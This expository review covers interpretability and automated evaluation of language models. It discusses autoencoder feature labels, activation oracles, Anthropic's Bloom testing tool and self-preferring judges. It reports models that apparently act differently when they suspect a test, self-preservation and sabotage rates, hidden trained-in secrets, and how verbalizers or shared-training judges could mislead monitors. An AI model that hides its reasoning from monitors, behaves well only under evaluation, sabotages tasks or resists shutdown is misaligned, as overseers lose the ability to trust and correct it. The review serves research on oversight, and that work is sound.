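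The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network turns each word into a distinct pattern of activity, and an autoencoder can pick out a feature that responds to, say, "return". The label "the word return" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues similarly note that a random network performs a basic computation, which the autoencoder might describe faithfully. They suggest that the network either preserves the sparse structure of language or adds to it, and leave open which.

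To look for a difference that the label scores had missed, they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, a difference the label scores did not reflect.

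Heap and colleagues limit their claim to averages and accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning. The result may also be specific to language. They cite an earlier study of networks that process chess games, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Single words already carry much of the meaning in language, while a useful chess concept such as a fork does not correspond to any single move.

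A feature labelled "flattery" could mislead an audit if it only responds to words such as "brilliant" and "insightful". The label would score well on ordinary text, because flattery usually contains such words. To test whether the feature represents flattery more generally, an auditor could write some passages that flatter without the usual vocabulary and others that use it innocently, as in "a brilliant white light". If the feature is inactive on the first set and active on the second, the label is too broad. People would have to write or at least check these passages, because a model that also associates flattery with those words might not produce them.

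### The same label with different scores

Scores for a trained network's features also depend on choices unrelated to the network. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by varying one step of the procedure at a time. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 250 features in most experiments. They changed the collection of text (four options), the random draw of example passages (five draws), the model that wrote the labels (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

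They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means that knowing which feature a score belongs to hardly helps predict the score. Values under 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

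| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when only the wording of the labels changed. But Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the stability. Paraphrases written by a person might have lowered the scores more. There is no sign that Gemini favored its own labels. In Pythia, its labels averaged 0.740 on simulation and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.753.

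Changing the examples had a much larger effect. For Pythia feature 2208, five draws of examples led to nearly identical labels, with an average similarity of 0.964 out of 1. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score was 0.650 every time. Since the label had barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the swings to the passages used for scoring. They conclude that checking whether labels are stable cannot replace checking whether scores are stable.

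Part of the instability may come from how the paper measured simulation. It describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but the prompt it prints asks for one number per text. If a feature's score rested on only ten texts, chance alone would make it very noisy. With a true correlation of 0.4, about 95% of such scores would fall between −0.3 and 0.8, a wider range than the one for feature 2208.

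The mean simulation score across 239 Pythia features also varied oddly, at 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. If chance had affected each feature separately, most of the variation would have cancelled out, and the mean would have moved by only a few hundredths. Something must have changed for many features at once, which choosing new examples for each feature does not explain.

Detection scores hardly change between draws, but their reliability across draws is poor because most features get nearly the same score. The scorer gives yes-or-no answers on up to ten active and ten inactive passages, so with a full set the score changes in steps of 0.05, and 0.650 means 13 right answers out of 20. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across Pythia's features was only about 0.05, or one answer.

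Van der Ben and colleagues were mainly interested in comparisons between designs of sparse autoencoder. They divided the variation in scores among five sources, and for simulation in Pythia they attributed 50% to the draw of examples, 38% to the text collection and 2% to the design. A new design may therefore score better because of a lucky draw. The researchers call these shares approximate and do not claim that the pattern holds for other scorers or untested layers.

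Rankings matter more than averages to an auditor, who has to choose particular features to watch. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another draw about as much as two random lists would. With 239 features, two random lists of ten share fewer than one feature on average. A shift that affected all features equally can't explain this, because it would have left the rankings unchanged.

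Some changes in ranking are legitimate when the text changes, since a feature for computer code will rarely activate on an encyclopedia. But the top ten for simulation also did not carry over between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws and publishing the reliability beside the score. This would show whether a score is repeatable, though a label for a random network could also pass that check.

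### When the simulator already knows the answer

Without a label, a feature's activity is almost impossible to guess, so a scorer has to rely on the label. A model's answers are often much easier to guess without an explanation, which is a problem for tests that judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied such tests with language models in place of human readers. The target was a text classifier, such as one that assigns an occupation to a short biography. A simulator model read about the task and, in some conditions, saw examples of the target's answers and explanations of them. It then predicted the target's answers to new texts. The explanations were lists of concepts, importance scores for each word, or written reasons.

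The target was wrong on half of the test items. The score is the average of the simulator's agreement with the target's correct answers and its agreement with the target's errors, so a simulator that did the task perfectly and ignored the target would score 0.5. Yet simulators that received only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even with full agreement on the correct answers, a score of 0.7 requires the simulator to give the same wrong answer as the target on at least 40% of the errors (2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4).

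Suppose that, in a test of explanations, the target sorts 20 biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and gets ten right and ten wrong. Both the target and the simulator may misclassify a surgeon's biography that focuses on clinics and patients as a physician's, so they share some errors.

| What the simulator receives | Matches on the 10 correct answers | Matches on the 10 errors | Score |
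|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 9 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Class names and an explanation | 9 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Numbered classes, no names | about 3.3 | about 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Numbered classes, with an explanation that reveals the names | 9 | 5 | 0.70 |

Reporting only the 0.75 in the second row would make the explanation look informative, but the explanation changed only one answer out of 20. Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem, even though it leaves the simulator guessing when it has no explanation. In the last row, an explanation that only connects "Class 0" with "surgeon" raises the score from 0.33 to 0.70. That increase makes it look far better than the explanation in the second row, although it contains no information about how the target decides.

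Poché and colleagues tested this by adding a dummy method whose only "concept" for each class was the class's name. When the class names were hidden, it beat every real method. Deleting the names from the explanations would not be enough, because words like "teeth" and "D.D.S." identify the dentist class just as well.

With the names visible, the quality of an explanation made little difference. In the real data for dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation for "dentist" listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another's listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against, yet both methods had the same average score, 0.712. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

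With Qwen 3.5 9B as the simulator, concepts and word scores gave small gains that were clearly different from zero, so the researchers do not claim that simulators ignore explanations. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Two other simulators showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse. All the simulators had 15 billion parameters or fewer and worked without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may use explanations better.

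Poché and colleagues attribute the simulators' high scores when given no explanations to prior knowledge of the tasks. That accounts for agreement on the target's correct answers, but not fully for agreement on its errors. Either the simulator and target make the same mistakes, or some of the human labels are wrong. Shared mistakes are more worrying for an audit. If an explainer, a simulator and a target all misinterpret the same texts in the same way, the simulator will predict the target well, and the explanation will get credit for accuracy that comes from the shared error.

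The obvious remedy is to score the simulator without the explanation as well and report the difference. Another of Paulo and colleagues' methods for feature labels uses a similar comparison, measuring how much better a model predicts a passage with the label than with a fixed dummy label. Poché and colleagues also recommend including a dummy explanation that reveals only the class names, and testing on more of the target's errors.

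### Translating activity into sentences

Newer methods train a language model to take in another model's internal activity at some point in a text and describe it in ordinary sentences, so they don't need a fixed list of features. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open questions about this activity. People cannot read the activity and write correct answers for training, so the method generates a "pseudo-labeled" dataset of activity, questions and answers. Later models of this kind, called activation oracles, learn from a wider range of tasks.

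Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with questions as well. Their system consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activity *h* into a text *V*(*h*), and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activity *R*(*V*(*h*)). Training rewards them for making the second activity close to the first. In the version that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses for Qwen3-8B, the reward is

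reward = −(1/*d*) Σ (*h*ᵢ − *R*(*V*(*h*))ᵢ)²

where *d* is the number of values in the activity and the sum runs over all of them. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, and anything else earns less.

According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what a given pattern of network activity encodes. The method instead counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activity from it.

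This is circular in the sense of the earlier sections, but only partly, because the text has to carry real information about the target's activity. During training, though, only another copy of the same model has to understand the text. If the verbalizer wrote "a harbour at dusk" whenever the target's activity encoded suspicion of a test, and the reconstructor learned to map that phrase back to the activity, the reconstruction could be excellent while the text misled every human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

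In practice the descriptions read as sensible English, partly because of how training begins. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), both models first learn from descriptions written by a teacher model. This makes them less likely to develop a private code, but it also means that a language model's selection of what to mention shapes the descriptions from the start.

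Plausible descriptions can still be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the input text, and that the rate of such claims does not fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation* adds that descriptions can reflect information already stored in the verbalizer. For example, if an activation encodes little more than "Paris", a verbalizer might add that the text mentions the Eiffel Tower because the two often appear together. That detail might help the reconstructor produce a Paris-like activation, in which case training would reward the error.

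### Translations tested against known facts

False claims about the input are easy to catch by comparing them with the text. The claims an auditor cares about, those about what a model knows or intends, are harder to check. Several studies from 2026 therefore check them against facts that the researchers know from elsewhere.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The dataset records each writer's native language, so the correct answers did not come from a model. Qwen3-8B had to name that language, either from the essay itself or from descriptions of its own activity at four to eight random points in the essay. The researchers tried 32 ways of asking, and with almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the essay.

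This comparison avoids the flaw that Poché and colleagues identified, because it measures what the same model can do without the descriptions. It is good evidence that Qwen's activity carries information about the writer that Qwen doesn't give when asked. It doesn't show that the rest of each description is true, or that Qwen uses the information when it answers a user.

A stricter test uses facts absent from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues from a formal definition that a monitor reading activity can outperform one reading the transcript only when the activity contains information the transcript lacks. Secrets that researchers have trained into a model meet this condition, and the paper cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which activation oracles recovered such secrets from conversations that never mentioned them. The essays don't meet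 the condition, because the clues to a writer's native language are all in the text, where a better reader might have found them. This limitation matters less in practice, where a monitor has to work with the readers available.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked how far an auditor can trust an oracle's individual answers, which come without any measure of confidence. They trained a secret word into models from the Qwen and Gemma families and compared five ways of estimating confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Giving the oracle a list of possible words and having it score each one made all four oracles more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other four methods.

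The drawback of this improvement for open-ended audits is that someone has to write the list of possible answers. If the true answer isn't on it, the oracle can only choose the best of the wrong ones. If a language model wrote the list of possible hidden goals, the list would reintroduce that model's assumptions, even though the activity comes from outside. An auditor could include options that are certainly false and see how much confidence the oracle gives them.

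Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the translations help with a whole investigation. On a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the translations did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The model's problem was known in advance, so an agent that gave a convincing but false explanation would have failed.

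They also used the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a case where nobody knew the right answer. The translations suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The researchers checked this and other findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Changing the prompt is particularly useful because, if a model suspects a test, removing the cues that make a situation look artificial should change its behavior, and that prediction can turn out to be false regardless of the translation.

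Developers have a growing need for such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading what it writes may reveal less.

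Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such monitors could use translations, but the evidence so far gives little reason to rely on translations alone. A false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time and can be corrected with other methods, but investigators have no reason to look further when a translation plausibly but wrongly describes a model's thoughts as harmless. Published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they mostly measure whether a tool can find something known to be there.

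## Bloom, where one model designs, runs and grades the test

A test that uses only a model's written output doesn't need access to the model's network, so it works on any model that people can talk to. Language models have written such tests since 2022. At first they supplied only the questions and answer keys. In Bloom, a testing tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, a model also invents the setting, plays the user and grades the results.

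### When models wrote only the questions

Ethan Perez and colleagues, whose 2022 work included early tests for sycophancy, also published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as the desire for power, wealth or survival. People wrote roughly a third of them. For the rest, a model wrote each question, and a model was then called separately to pick the answer that showed the trait. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

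*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared the human-written and model-written questions. A model's score should hardly depend on who wrote the questions, but Claude 3 Haiku's scores on the two sets differed by 23 percentage points on average. In the most extreme case, it chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The researchers also found that the answer keys for some categories, including power-seeking, were entirely reversed, which the spot checks had missed. If the 88% comes from a reversed key, the true figure would be 12%, and Haiku would look less power-seeking on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones.

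A newer model wrote replacement questions that narrowed the average gap to two or three points, but only after the researchers told it which topics the human questions covered. The definition of the trait did not specify which topics to cover, and people and models had chosen different ones.

Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, measured how misleading a model's agreement with its own answer key can be. Models wrote small reasoning puzzles, each with a more and a less plausible answer, and then solved them. Llama 2 70B chose the answer it had marked as correct 86% of the time, but human raters accepted only 46% of a sample of its puzzles as valid. If the sample was typical, raters would have rejected at least 40% of the model's puzzles even though the model agreed with its own key on them.

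### Four stages from one description

A Bloom test begins with a seed, a file that contains a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, and settings such as which model fills each role. Gupta and colleagues divide the rest into four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model expands the description and examples into an account of how the behaviour works and why it matters. This context also helps keep the models running the test from refusing to take part.
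2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the target's instructions and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. It adapts to the target's replies as it tries to bring out the behaviour.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and also for qualities such as realism. Another model, the meta-judge, then writes a report on the whole set.

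The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In a test for delusional sycophancy, the user might believe they can communicate with their pet by telepathy. A target that encourages the belief would score higher than one that gently explains why telepathy is impossible.

The rollout model assesses whether the behaviour has occurred before the judge does, because it can end a conversation once it concludes that the target has shown the behaviour. In one set of tests with up to 25 turns, it ended 45% of the conversations early for this reason. It may stop before the target has done anything clear if it interprets the behaviour too broadly, or keep pressing a target that has already shown the behaviour in another form if it interprets it too narrowly.

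Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to generate a few sample tests before the main run, check whether they capture the intended behaviour, and revise the settings until they do. This adds human judgement from outside the model, but how much it adds depends on how carefully the researchers read the samples.

### Claude as both examiner and examinee

Claude Opus 4.1 filled every non-target role in the published benchmarks. It was also one of the 16 targets, as were several other Claude models. According to the chart in Anthropic's announcement, the Claude models had the lowest rates of the tested behaviours overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0% for delusional sycophancy and sabotage, 10% for self-preservation and 43% for favouring itself. DeepSeek V3's rates were between 70% and 91% for most behaviours.

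General favouritism towards Claude is an unlikely explanation, since Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation, almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87%. But the Claude models may share a blind spot, because Anthropic trained them all according to its own view of good behaviour, and Opus 4.1 probably applies a similar view when it writes and grades tests. If Opus 4.1 and the other Claude models all fail to detect some form of sycophancy, it could be common in their answers but missing from the scenarios and the scores.

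The low rates might also reflect how Claude behaves when it suspects a test. Only four targets repeatedly showed signs of knowing they were being tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4. The three Claude models' rates of sycophancy and sabotage were at or near zero. Grok 4's rates were between 43% and 70%, so noticing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Still, the Claude models' rates may understate how often they do these things with real users.

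The description given to Bloom defines sabotage as an ability, but the benchmark score also depends on willingness, because the target's instructions tell it to pursue a harmful side task in secret. Opus 4.5 probably scored zero because it declined, not because it lacked the ability. Gupta and colleagues elsewhere call the quantity "ability and willingness", which is more accurate, but a single rate cannot distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails.

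Such ambiguities matter because developers use these scores to make safety claims. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

### What happens when one model writes and grades

Research on tasks with clearer standards shows how biases from writing a test and from grading it can combine. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. The researchers measured bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means a model ranked better on its own test.

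| Model | Wrote the test; separate metric graded it | Wrote and graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the test. Changing only the grader would have removed most of Claude's bias but little of GPT-4.1's. The comparison has no neutral standard, since the other two models may be biased as well.

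The test-writing bias also appears on tests where answers are either right or wrong. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how each of seven models did on tests it had written and on human-made tests of mathematics and language understanding. The models did better on their own tests, mostly because of errors in the answer keys. A model that made a mistake in the key tended to repeat it when it took the test, and so got credit for a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to this effect, and much less to the choice of topics or the style of writing. Bloom has no answer key, but a judge and a target with the same training could similarly share a mistake.

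### Models with planted quirks

Nobody knows how sycophantic an ordinary model is, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they had set themselves. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects or becoming peppier as a conversation went on. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and the researchers repeated this three times. They hid the instruction from both the rollout model and the judge.

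Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The rate for defending objects rose from nearly zero in the ordinary model to about 70% in the instructed one, and the rate for deferring to users rose from about zero to 44%. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about 65% and the instructed one 57% when Bloom had example conversations to work from. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model did promote itself that much. They may be right, but they looked for this explanation only after the test had failed to find a difference.

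The test could have failed if the rollout model had not brought out the quirks, or if the judge had missed them or also reported them in the ordinary model. Nine successes are therefore good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that fits its description.

Gupta and colleagues used the same description to instruct the quirky model and to seed the test, so these results are not evidence that the description is a good one. If a description of flattery mentioned only praise for users' work, Bloom could separate the two versions of the model perfectly and still miss a model that flatters people by hiding bad news from them.

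A published report from the experiment shows how hard such problems are to see. For the quirk called "contextual optimism", the meta-judge praised the ordinary model for resisting false claims of authority and keeping consistent ethical standards, which have little to do with optimism. The quirk's description may have been broader than its name, or the scenarios may have drifted from the description. The quirk still counted among the experiment's nine successes because the instructed model scored higher.

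A stronger test would plant the behaviour using something other than Bloom's own description. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to this. The researchers trained models on stories that involved sabotage, then used Bloom to test whether the models gave harmful advice, for example about insulin doses, after a rude message. They instructed the model playing the user only to act like a normal user and, in one condition, to be rude once, without telling it which behaviour they were testing for. GPT-4.1 judged the conversations.

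Severe sabotage appeared in 9.1% of the conversations with a rude user when the training had included 100 sabotage stories, and in 27.5% when it had included 2,000. The rate stayed near zero in models trained without such stories. The stories caused the behaviour, and Bloom's description only guided the search for it. But the researchers knew what they expected to find when they wrote the description, so the experiment doesn't show that Bloom would have detected a form of sabotage they hadn't thought of.

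### Forty transcripts scored by people

The main outside evidence for Bloom's judge comes from 40 transcripts that Gupta and colleagues scored by hand after they had finished designing the judge's instructions. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours. The researchers then had 11 models score the same transcripts and calculated how well each model's ranking of them matched the human one:

| Judge | Rank correlation with human scores |
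|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

Forty transcripts leave considerable uncertainty. The usual approximation converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *r* = 0.86 and *n* = 40, *z* is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to *r* gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. For Sonnet 4.5, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.86. Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals than this formula gives. Opus is probably a good judge of these transcripts overall, but three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to tell whether it judges any particular behaviour well.

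Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than with borderline cases alone. They argue that agreement at the extremes matters most, because the elicitation rate depends on a cutoff. That's partly true, but the cutoff is 7, and a conversation that should score 6 or 8 isn't extreme. If many of a target's conversations fall near the cutoff, small errors by the judge could change the rate considerably.

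They also caution that Claude's advantage probably comes partly from the judge's prompts, which they refined on the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 might have done better with prompts refined on its own failures. Its scores also varied more when it judged the same transcript five times, which would lower its correlation with human scores. The Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, but a consistent judge can still be repeating a mistake.

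The Claude judges also agreed closely with each other. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.85, higher than Sonnet's correlation with the human scores. A partial correlation estimates how much the two judges agree beyond what their shared agreement with people would produce:

(0.852 − 0.856 × 0.747) / √((1 − 0.856²)(1 − 0.747²)) ≈ 0.62

When the two judges differ from the human scores, they therefore tend to differ in the same direction. They may be making the same mistakes, but if the human scores contain errors, two accurate judges would also agree with each other more than with the people. A second, independent set of human scores would help distinguish these explanations.

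The human scores come from outside the models, so the judge could have failed this check, as GPT-OSS-120B nearly did. But the people who scored the transcripts had also developed the judge's instructions by reading transcripts and correcting its failures. The check shows that Opus's scores reflect their idea of each behaviour, and people with a different idea of sycophancy might have scored the same conversations differently.

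### A different model makes a different test

Gupta and colleagues also changed the models in individual stages. For ideation, they took OpenAI's published definition of political bias and had four models each write 100 scenarios to test for it. Another model classified the results.

Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok mostly had users ask for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly had them ask about policy. An auditor who used GPT-5 would learn much more about how a target handles neutral policy questions than about how it responds to partisan users.

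Two politically charged examples also made the questions more charged on both sides. The model wrote mostly neutral policy questions when it had web access and a suggestion to consult the two main parties' platforms. The report is inconsistent about the effect of the ideation model's reasoning effort. The effect was negligible according to the main text, but according to the appendix, turning extended reasoning off gave an almost perfect political balance.

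No model or setting produced many cultural questions, one of the three types in OpenAI's scheme, along with opinion and policy questions. Comparing the four models would have revealed their different slants but not this shared gap, which was found because the categories came from another source.

To test the rollout stage, the researchers had four models run the conversations with quirky and ordinary targets, keeping the scenarios and the judge the same. With most of the four, the target with the quirk of becoming peppier scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the difference was only about 1 point. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the target hardly had the quirk.

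Opus 4.1 was best at bringing out the quirks, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the results. A fairer comparison would have each model run scenarios from several writers. Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 better at simulating complex technical environments, such as those for coding tests, so it wasn't weaker in general.

Swapping the model can also make little difference. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) mostly used a Gemma 4 model to run Bloom. They compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found the two interchangeable, with almost perfect agreement between their scores. But both models worked from the same descriptions, so the swap did not test the descriptions, just as changing the generator did not test PERSONA's descriptions.

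Skapars and Manino also applied each behaviour's judge to the conversations from tests of the other behaviours, a check that can expose faulty descriptions. A judge for political bias, for example, should give low scores to conversations about dangerous medical advice. Most judges passed, but the one for reinforcing delusions gave high scores too often, probably because its criteria were underspecified. Campbell and Fiske recommended the same kind of check for psychological tests, and Bloom users can run it on conversations they already have.

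### How stable are the rankings?

Even if the rates depend on the settings, the order of the models might not. Gupta and colleagues examined this with a test for self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour itself when it should be neutral. The target sees several options, such as research abstracts, one of which is supposedly its own work, and picks the best. (This concerns the target's choices, though the same bias can affect a judge that scores its own answers.)

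Anthropic had already run such a test for the documentation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom ranked the same four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Two random rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom examples that copied the earlier test's format. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

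The two tests also measured slightly different things. The earlier one measured how much more often a model chose an option when it carried the model's name. Bloom counts every choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever reason the model gives, so a model choosing at random among three equally good options would score 33%. The score can also fall without the model becoming a fairer judge. When Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, its score fell mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

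To see whether the order held, the researchers varied three settings and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every ranking is identical and near 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. It is easier to interpret as the average correlation between two of the rankings, (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of rankings:

| Setting | Rankings | *W* | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
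| Number of example conversations | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to the first two settings and more sensitive to the third. Even the first two values largely reflect Sonnet 4.5 coming out least biased nearly every time. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three are ordered randomly, *W* averages about 0.7. The reported values are no higher than that, so they are no evidence that the order of the other three models was stable.

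*W* also cannot fall below 0.6 if the same model comes last in every ranking, unless there are ties. Anthropic's announcement claims that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four models however the researchers set these options. Unless some models tied, the value of 0.38 contradicts that claim, because it means Sonnet 4.5 was not the least biased at every level of reasoning effort.

Skapars and Manino found larger changes among four small models when they replaced Bloom's rollout stage with a more intensive search for bad behaviour. Ordinary Bloom had made Qwen3.5-4B look safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on three behaviours, including encouraging self-harm. Under the stronger search, the two looked equally unsafe. The stronger search also influences which answers the target gives, so its results don't simply correct the first ranking. It measures what a model can plausibly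 be led to write, while ordinary Bloom comes closer to measuring what the model writes unprompted. But a model may look safe in a Bloom test only because the rollout stage was bad at bringing out its faults.

### Separate roles, often the same model

Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users choose separate models to write the scenarios, run the conversations and judge them. The example in the documentation still uses Claude models for all three roles, with GPT-5 mini as the target. The tool also includes 20 ready-made behaviour descriptions, which save work and make results easier to compare, but any mistake in a description affects every team that uses it.

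Researchers often use the same model for more than one role. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 both to run Petri's conversations and to judge them, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Sharing a model does less harm when the aim is to compare versions of one target. In *Alignment Forecasting*, every version of GPT-4.1 was tested with the same 1,500 starting instructions, so a judge that scored them all too harshly by the same amount would not affect the differences between them. But the average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 out of 10, and a judge that reacted to a change in style between versions could produce a gap of that size.

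How a judge interprets a behaviour can also affect a model's training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used Bloom conversations on 20 behaviours to teach a model to predict its own conduct. The researchers changed a conversation partway through, let the model finish it, and had a judge score the result. The model then learned to predict that score. If the judge overlooks polite agreement with a falsehood, a model trained this way can learn to report that it isn't sycophantic, and its prediction will match the judge's score.

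## Judges that score their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs too generously. It can arise whenever a model judges itself, as gpt-oss-20b did in the audit of 53 traits. To measure the bias, researchers need to know what scores the outputs deserved, but that is usually what they were using the judge to determine. If a judge picks its own answer 80% of the time, it may be biased, or its answer may be better 80% of the time.

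### Early evidence

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under human and model judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude's was 25% higher when Claude judged. But GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to conclude whether models are biased towards their own answers. They said a controlled experiment would be hard because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

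Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. The preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the label on one of two news datasets, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

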